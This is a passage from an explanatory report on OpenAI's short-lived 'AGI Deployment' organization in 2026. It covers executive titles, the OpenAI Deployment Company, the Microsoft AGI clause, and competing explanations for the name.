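News outlets differed on Simo's title. When she stepped down in July, Reuters called her CEO of AGI deployment, but *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026) called her the "chief of applications" and PYMNTS called her "CEO of Applications". Fortune used both titles within three days in August. Its article on Lightcap's departure used the old Applications title, and *OpenAI swaps chief revenue officer amid executive departures* (Lazarus, 2026) used the new AGI deployment title in quotation marks.

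Many writers probably used Simo's old title because they knew it better. She had been CEO of Applications for seven months and had worked under the new title for only ten days before her leave. "Applications" also gives readers a better idea of what she did. The use of the old title therefore does not show that OpenAI had gone back to the old name.

OpenAI may have renamed the organization without updating one of its most senior titles. In May, seven weeks after the renaming, Tokenfeed still gave Raji's title as chief technology officer of applications. OpenAI might have kept the title because he had a well-defined technical job, or The Verge might have used an outdated title.

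Nobody is known to have become CEO of AGI Deployment after Simo. Brockman kept the title of president. Sottiaux, whose control of ChatGPT and Codex came closest to Simo's, was head of core product and platform in June, according to *OpenAI’s new ‘super app’ boss hopes to persuade users* (Nolan, 2026). In October, *OpenAI's head of ChatGPT says most Internet actions will soon be taken* (nextbigwhat, 2026) called him head of ChatGPT, while a Chinese article, *“重置大神”Tibo* (龙), called him head of product and platform. None of these titles includes "AGI" or "deployment".

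The name "AGI Deployment" had probably lapsed by autumn 2026, without any announcement. OpenAI is not known to have used it for a current organization that autumn. That is weak evidence on its own, because people interviewed about ChatGPT have little reason to mention an internal department, and the name could survive in a staff directory. The division of Simo's job is better evidence, because Altman had given the name to the organization she led, and after July its parts were no longer all under her.

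Brockman was by then setting priorities for the business as well as product. According to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), he told staff on 3 December that the company's "north star" would be "time-discounted revenue", which gives more weight to money that arrives soon. He wanted teams to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it and to plan six months ahead instead of two years. Weekly users were now a less important measure, because a larger audience does not by itself produce income. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its target.

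In 2025, an instruction like this would have fallen within Simo's job. Brockman gave it as president, without needing a separate title covering applications or deployment. He exempted long-term work such as drug development and reasoning models from the six-month rule.

### The OpenAI Deployment Company

On 11 May, while Simo was on leave, OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, which sends engineers to work inside other organizations and build AI systems for them. Despite the similar name, it is a separate company that OpenAI controls, and it did not replace AGI Deployment.

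| | AGI Deployment | OpenAI Deployment Company |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Organization inside OpenAI | Separate company with outside investors |
| Work | Building and selling OpenAI's products, plus other business functions | Fitting AI systems into individual clients' operations |
| Customers | Consumers, developers and businesses | Organizations that want engineers to work with them |
| Staff | More than half of OpenAI's workforce | About 150 people expected from its first acquisition |
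| Funding | No published budget | More than $4 billion at launch |

The company's employees, called forward deployed engineers, work alongside a client's own staff. They first look for where AI would be most useful, then choose a few tasks with the client's managers. After that they design, test and install a system that connects OpenAI's models to the client's data and software. Customers with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription have to do most of this work themselves.

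To get experienced staff quickly, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm whose clients included Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. The purchase still needed regulatory approval when OpenAI announced it.

OpenAI owns a majority of the Deployment Company. Its 19 partners are investment firms, consultancies and companies that install business software, led by the private equity firm TPG. The investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, which are potential customers. Axios noted in April that AI companies make such deals in the hope that the businesses will come to depend on their models and grow into large customers.

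The Deployment Company is probably the joint venture that Lightcap left his job as chief operating officer to work on. Five weeks earlier, Simo had mentioned a venture with private equity firms in her memo, and Axios reported that it was valued at $10 billion before new investment. If outsiders invested $4 billion at that valuation, they would own about 29%, which fits OpenAI's statement that it kept a majority. Lightcap was reporting to Altman by then, so the last stage of the project would have taken place outside AGI Deployment.

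The two organizations still had to work together. OpenAI said the new company would keep its clients in contact with OpenAI's research, product and "in-house deployment teams", so OpenAI was keeping some similar work for itself. The new company also started small for the market it hoped to reach, with 150 employees and 2,000 businesses connected to its partners, or about one employee for every 13 potential clients. OpenAI said it would use part of the investment to buy more firms.

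## What the new name was taken to mean

OpenAI gave no public reason for the name "AGI Deployment", as far as anyone has reported. Outsiders offered four explanations: that OpenAI thought AGI was close, that it was turning to agents that do paid work, that it wanted to impress investors before a stock-market listing, or that the name meant very little. Most of the evidence is about what OpenAI was doing in 2026 and is only indirectly related to the name.

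### What OpenAI said about it

When Altman created Applications in May 2025, OpenAI published his message to staff. In it he explained that he wanted someone else to run the products because the former research lab had also become a product company and an infrastructure company. The new name instead became public through a leaked memo, and the passages reporters published don't explain it. OpenAI's spokespeople told several news outlets why Sora was ending, but the statements those outlets quoted don't mention the name.

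According to The AI Daily Brief, Simo defended the change of direction on X, writing that when new bets start to work, as Codex had, it was "very important to double down on them and avoid distractions". This explains the superapp but not the new name, since she could have written the same thing as CEO of Applications.

Reuters came closest to an explanation in July, when it linked Simo's new title to executives' focus on robotics, AGI and the superapp, but it did not attribute the link to OpenAI. The explanation also fits her job poorly, because robotics and AGI research belonged to Chen's side of the company and only the superapp was clearly a product of the organization Altman renamed.

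### Whether OpenAI thought AGI was close

Altman and Brockman said in early 2026 that AGI was close. At an event in India in February, Altman called it "pretty close" and said OpenAI's internal models were speeding up its research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. He now expected a faster "takeoff", a period in which AI helps build better AI and progress accelerates. The same month, he told another Indian audience that early forms of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, might be only a couple of years away, according to Outlook Business' *By 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could reside in data*. Soon after the March memo, Brockman told Kantrowitz it was "extremely clear" that OpenAI would have AGI within a couple of years.

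Altman's other remarks make it harder to tell what he believed. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026) reported that a few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by* reported that he had also proposed agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and moving on to superintelligence. He used the term so loosely that he could have put it in a department's name without thinking that OpenAI had reached a particular milestone.

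How close AGI was also depended on the definition, and at least four were in use around OpenAI:

| Definition | What AI must be able to do | Position in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with a high degree of autonomy | Not reached |
| The Information | Roughly match people | Disputed |
| Brockman | Handle almost any intellectual task done on a computer, though unevenly | "70-80% there", by his estimate |
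| OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft | Generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter |

The looser definition in The Information's report was the most open to argument. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had just said that AGI already existed, because an AI agent might create an app that briefly won a few billion users. But he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero, according to The AI Daily Brief. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, called existing AI "impressive, general, but not yet AGI", because it was still worse than most people at some mental tasks. If Altman had the Charter's much higher standard in mind, he was naming the department after something OpenAI could not yet deploy.

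OpenAI also had a contractual reason to be careful with the term AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison traced a provision under which Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any such declaration. The two companies confirmed in February 2026 that the definition and the process still applied, so a formal claim of AGI in March would have gone to the panel, but nobody reported that OpenAI made one. According to Fortune (2025), Wired had reported an earlier debate within OpenAI over whether a research paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder to declare AGI later.

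The clause appeared to end on 27 April, a month after the renaming. Under the new terms, OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI may still have expected AGI soon, although it gave up a right that AGI would have triggered. Microsoft's license also became non-exclusive immediately, and OpenAI may have preferred some freedom now to more freedom after an argument about what counts as AGI.

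Although a company can prepare to release a system it doesn't have yet, OpenAI's other decisions that spring don't look much like preparations for the one described in the Charter. Altman handed off direct oversight of safety in the same memo, a few weeks after OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, and Simo's organization kept selling its existing products.

A more modest version of this explanation, that the product department might have been called "AGI Deployment" because it released each step towards AGI, is easier to defend. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had treated developing its technology and deploying it as separate efforts, but now had to see how people used AI in knowledge work in order to develop it further. He said the strategy had changed "because of the phase of the technology". On 26 April, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) described "iterative deployment" as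 OpenAI's long-held strategy of releasing increasingly capable systems in steps, so that society can adapt to each one. Both statements fit this reading of the name, but neither man is known to have explained it that way.

### A turn to agents that do paid work

The day after the memo, The AI Daily Brief connected the name with paid work. It argued that AI could already do almost any specific, self-contained task very well, so "task-level AGI" had effectively arrived. It said AI still failed at long chains of tasks with little human supervision, and that companies would pay for agents that could manage them. It concluded that "Work AGI" was the only kind that mattered to the leading labs, and took the new name, the superapp and the end of Sora as a declaration of this.

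It supported the argument by comparing the $680 billion advertising market with $40 trillion of knowledge work that AI might automate. The figures measure different things, because customers would not pay an AI company the full value of the work it automates, but AI companies would need to collect only 1.7% of the $40 trillion to match the whole advertising market. If the larger estimate is even roughly right, OpenAI would have a clear financial reason to put a coding agent ahead of a video app.

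Parekh also saw a move from consumers to businesses, "specifically to head off a fast ramping Anthropic". He gave less weight to the word AGI and described it as OpenAI's version of the term, "however defined out there".

The products that followed, including ChatGPT Work, fit this explanation well, as does the Deployment Company. It also gets some support from the Charter, which defines AGI by economically valuable work, and from Altman's hope that Spud would "really accelerate the economy".

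Brockman partly disagreed. When Kantrowitz suggested that OpenAI had been winning with consumers but was now moving to business, Brockman replied that this wasn't quite the choice. He expected people to use the superapp for both work and personal life, as they use a laptop, and said that chat would become "your personal AGI". His examples of personal use included help with a wedding speech.

He had a good reason to reassure ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of consumers, but OpenAI's actions partly support him. The company was giving workplace uses a higher priority without giving up the consumer business. It was expanding advertising in ChatGPT and had hired Dave Dugan, a former Meta executive, to lead that effort. It planned to show ads to everyone on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper subscription. In his May memo, quoted by The Decoder, Brockman said he wanted to win "across both consumer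 and enterprise".

Timing is a bigger problem with using these products to explain the name. OpenAI declared a "code red" in December 2025 and Simo gave her speech about side quests, both before the memo. The company would probably have built the same coding and office tools if Altman had kept the name "Applications". The record is good evidence that OpenAI turned towards agents, but much weaker evidence that Altman chose "AGI Deployment" to announce that turn.

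### A message to investors

OpenAI was still raising money when Altman wrote the memo. It had raised $110 billion and wanted another $10 billion by the end of the month, according to The AI Daily Brief. It then closed the round at $122 billion, which valued the company at $852 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic each expected to go public within about a year.

The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) wrote on 7 April, in *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO*, that the two companies' recent announcements were meant to prepare for these listings. She wrote that ChatGPT was losing consumers to Google's Gemini and Anthropic was putting pressure on OpenAI's sales to businesses, so Altman needed "a big win" and "everything is riding on" Spud. Lessin (2026) also thought Altman was betting everything on the next model and the infrastructure to run it, and cited the expected listings as background.

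Neither of them argued that Altman chose the name to please investors, though earlier criticism of the industry could support that claim. Before the renaming, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, had written in *The AGI Mythology* that the promise of transformative AI was central to the industry's pitch to investors. The name "AGI Deployment" would suit that pitch because it suggests that the company already has a plan for selling the technology.

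However, the name can hardly have raised OpenAI's valuation in the funding round. On the day of the memo, The Information reported a recent valuation of $730 billion, in a passage that Parekh reproduces. Adding the $122 billion of new money gives exactly the later figure of $852 billion, so the underlying valuation had not changed. Investors had also promised about nine tenths of the money by the day of the memo, so the memo could have helped OpenAI raise at most the last $12 billion.

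The planned listing is a more plausible motive, because OpenAI still had to persuade public investors, but the word "AGI" might not have attracted them. Shay Boloor, a market strategist at Futurum Equities, told Fortune in August 2025 that markets reward execution, not vague stories about "someday superintelligence". Investors who agreed might have liked "Deployment" but been put off by "AGI".

OpenAI also did little to put the name in front of investors. Altman used it in a message to staff, and the company published no announcement of it. He may have expected the message to leak, as OpenAI's internal messages often did, but a leak is an unreliable way to reach investors. In a document for private investors that CNBC obtained that week, OpenAI wrote about its dependence on Microsoft, its need for compute, its spending and its legal fight with Elon Musk. Companies write such documents to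 disclose risks, so an investor would not expect to find much about a plan for AGI, but this one shows that OpenAI could speak to its backers in much more concrete terms.

The listing explains the reorganization better than it explains the name. A company preparing to make its accounts public has good reason to close an expensive video app and concentrate on paying customers. Olson's point about Spud also described Altman's position that spring better than it predicted what followed. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for its listing on 8 June, less than seven weeks after releasing Spud, and released a newer main model a month after filing.

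### A label with little behind it

Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and frequent critic of OpenAI's finances, mocked the new name. The case for his skepticism is strong, because Simo's responsibilities and products stayed essentially the same.

The term AGI had also become less useful. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *The term AGI is almost useless* that AGI is a "fuzzy cloud" of many related ideas in the same general direction. When the technology was far away, the differences between those ideas hardly mattered, and people in the early 2000s used the term mainly to contrast their aim with AI built for narrow purposes. As AI advanced, people had to say which of those ideas they meant. The name "AGI Deployment" leaves this unclear, which matters because the Charter and The Information define AGI differently.

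AI companies had been moving away from the term "AGI". According to Feedbagel's *AI Companies Shift Away from "AGI" Terminology in Marketing and Communications*, a summary of a Verge article by Hayden Field, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all stopped promoting AGI as their goal. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* reported that Altman had called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "always disliked" it, and that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, considered it outdated. It also reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that AI would soon reach AGI as defined in his company's contract with OpenAI.

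Gizmodo suspected that the companies were giving up the term "AGI" because large language models could not reach it. The models have advanced a great deal since the research Gizmodo cited, and there are simpler explanations. People disagreed about what the term meant, and if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, that could affect a contract worth billions of dollars.

This trend makes it harder to dismiss Altman's choice completely. Seven months after saying that "AGI" wasn't a very useful term, he put it in the name of the organization that contained most of OpenAI's staff. He could have called it "Products" and attracted no attention. He may have wanted to encourage employees who had just learned that a well-known product was closing. The AI Daily Brief described his promise about Spud as partly a "rallying call" to staff, and the new name could have served the same purpose even if it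 changed nobody's job.

### How OpenAI used "AGI" after the renaming

OpenAI used the term "AGI" sparingly in April and more freely in June. *Our principles*, which Altman published three days after the release of GPT-5.5, uses it only twice, once in OpenAI's mission and once in a reference to other companies' efforts. The pseudonymous newsletter writer caput, in *Their principles*, counted 12 uses in the 2018 Charter. In *Our principles*, Altman wrote of "truly general AI" and "superintelligence" instead. heise online wrote that OpenAI had "rhetorically defused" AGI as its holy grail, and TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* also noted how little the document mentions AGI.

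In its Charter, OpenAI made one of its most unusual promises: if a responsible, safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. Altman did not repeat this promise in the 2026 principles. He wrote only that OpenAI might sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. OpenAI expected AGI within a couple of years and was losing business customers to Anthropic, so it had a practical reason not to repeat the promise. Altman may also have wanted a shorter and more general document.

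The clearest later evidence comes from a note of 8 June by Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. TechRadar called it "Built to benefit everyone", while OpenAI's website has it under the title *Built for broad benefit*, so the company may have changed the title. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, set out three goals:

- **An automated AI researcher:** AI might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside its own researchers
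- **A faster-growing economy:** AI would speed up science and productivity, and OpenAI would try to make sure that people shared the gains widely
- **A "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth:** people would use it in whatever way they chose

The second goal repeats the phrase Altman had used about Spud in March, and the third repeats Brockman's phrase for the future of ChatGPT. Both goals depend heavily on the kind of work that Simo's organization did. Altman and Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI had gone through a research phase and then a product phase, and was entering a third in which the "bigger task" was to turn the abilities of advanced AI into tools people could use. This could reasonably explain the name "AGI Deployment", but they didn't present it as an explanation or mention the organization.

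"AGI" appears six times in the note. Two uses are in statements of OpenAI's mission, and three treat AGI as still to come, as in research "toward AGI" and a future "post-AGI world". The sixth is "personal AGI", which sounds much more like a product. Altman and Pachocki also wrote that they did not want to automate everything and that people should decide what is worth doing. An assistant that helps its owner act on those decisions differs from the Charter's idea of AGI, and a product department could plausibly sell it.

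The note is also evidence for the investor explanation, because OpenAI published it on the day it filed for its listing. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* said the timing made the note read more like public relations. If so, OpenAI did think "AGI" would help its public image that summer, at least alongside promises about shared benefits, but it didn't use the name of Simo's organization for that purpose.

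### How the explanations compare with what happened

Each explanation leads to different expectations about money, products and how long the name would last:

| Explanation | Money and compute | Products | The name |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI was close | A budget for releasing AGI | A model that OpenAI called AGI | More fitting with each new model |
| Agents would do paid work | More chips for coding and office tools | Agents, especially for businesses | Useful while those products were new |
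| Investors were the audience | Less spending on products that lost money | Products with reliable revenue | In public use until the listing |
| It meant little | No change because of the name | No change because of the name | Easy to drop |
| **What happened** | No published budget; Sora's chips were to help run coding and business products | Codex for general work and ChatGPT Work; no model formally declared AGI | Apparently out of use by autumn, before the listing |

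The financial record is the least helpful. Without a budget for the organization, nobody can check whether OpenAI set aside money for releasing AGI. Either paid work or the listing could explain the transfer of Sora's chips, since business customers were also the best source of revenue.

OpenAI's products most clearly support the view that the company was turning to agents. They count against the strict claim that the product organization existed to release AGI as the Charter defines it, because OpenAI went through several generations of models in 2026 without formally declaring that any of them met that definition. They provide little evidence for or against Brockman's looser idea of AGI, which he expected to arrive gradually and unevenly.

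The name's short life is some evidence that it meant little. It also counts against both the AGI and the investor explanations, since OpenAI's models were improving and its listing was still ahead when the name fell out of use. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Simo's illness and the division of her job could also have ended the name's use. If she had stayed, "AGI Deployment" might well have lasted until the listing.

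Most of these explanations are compatible. Most office work now consists of the computer tasks in Brockman's definition of AGI. Someone who believed that this kind of AI was close would likely build agents for work and expect investors to value the revenue. The old agreement with Microsoft connected AGI with making money more crudely, by defining AGI in terms of profit. Altman could have believed all of this and still chosen a name that changed nothing in the organization.

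The main conflict is between the strict version of the first explanation and the view that the name meant little. An organization preparing to release AI that could outperform people at most paid work would have needed plans, safeguards or powers that Applications lacked, and no report describes AGI Deployment having any.
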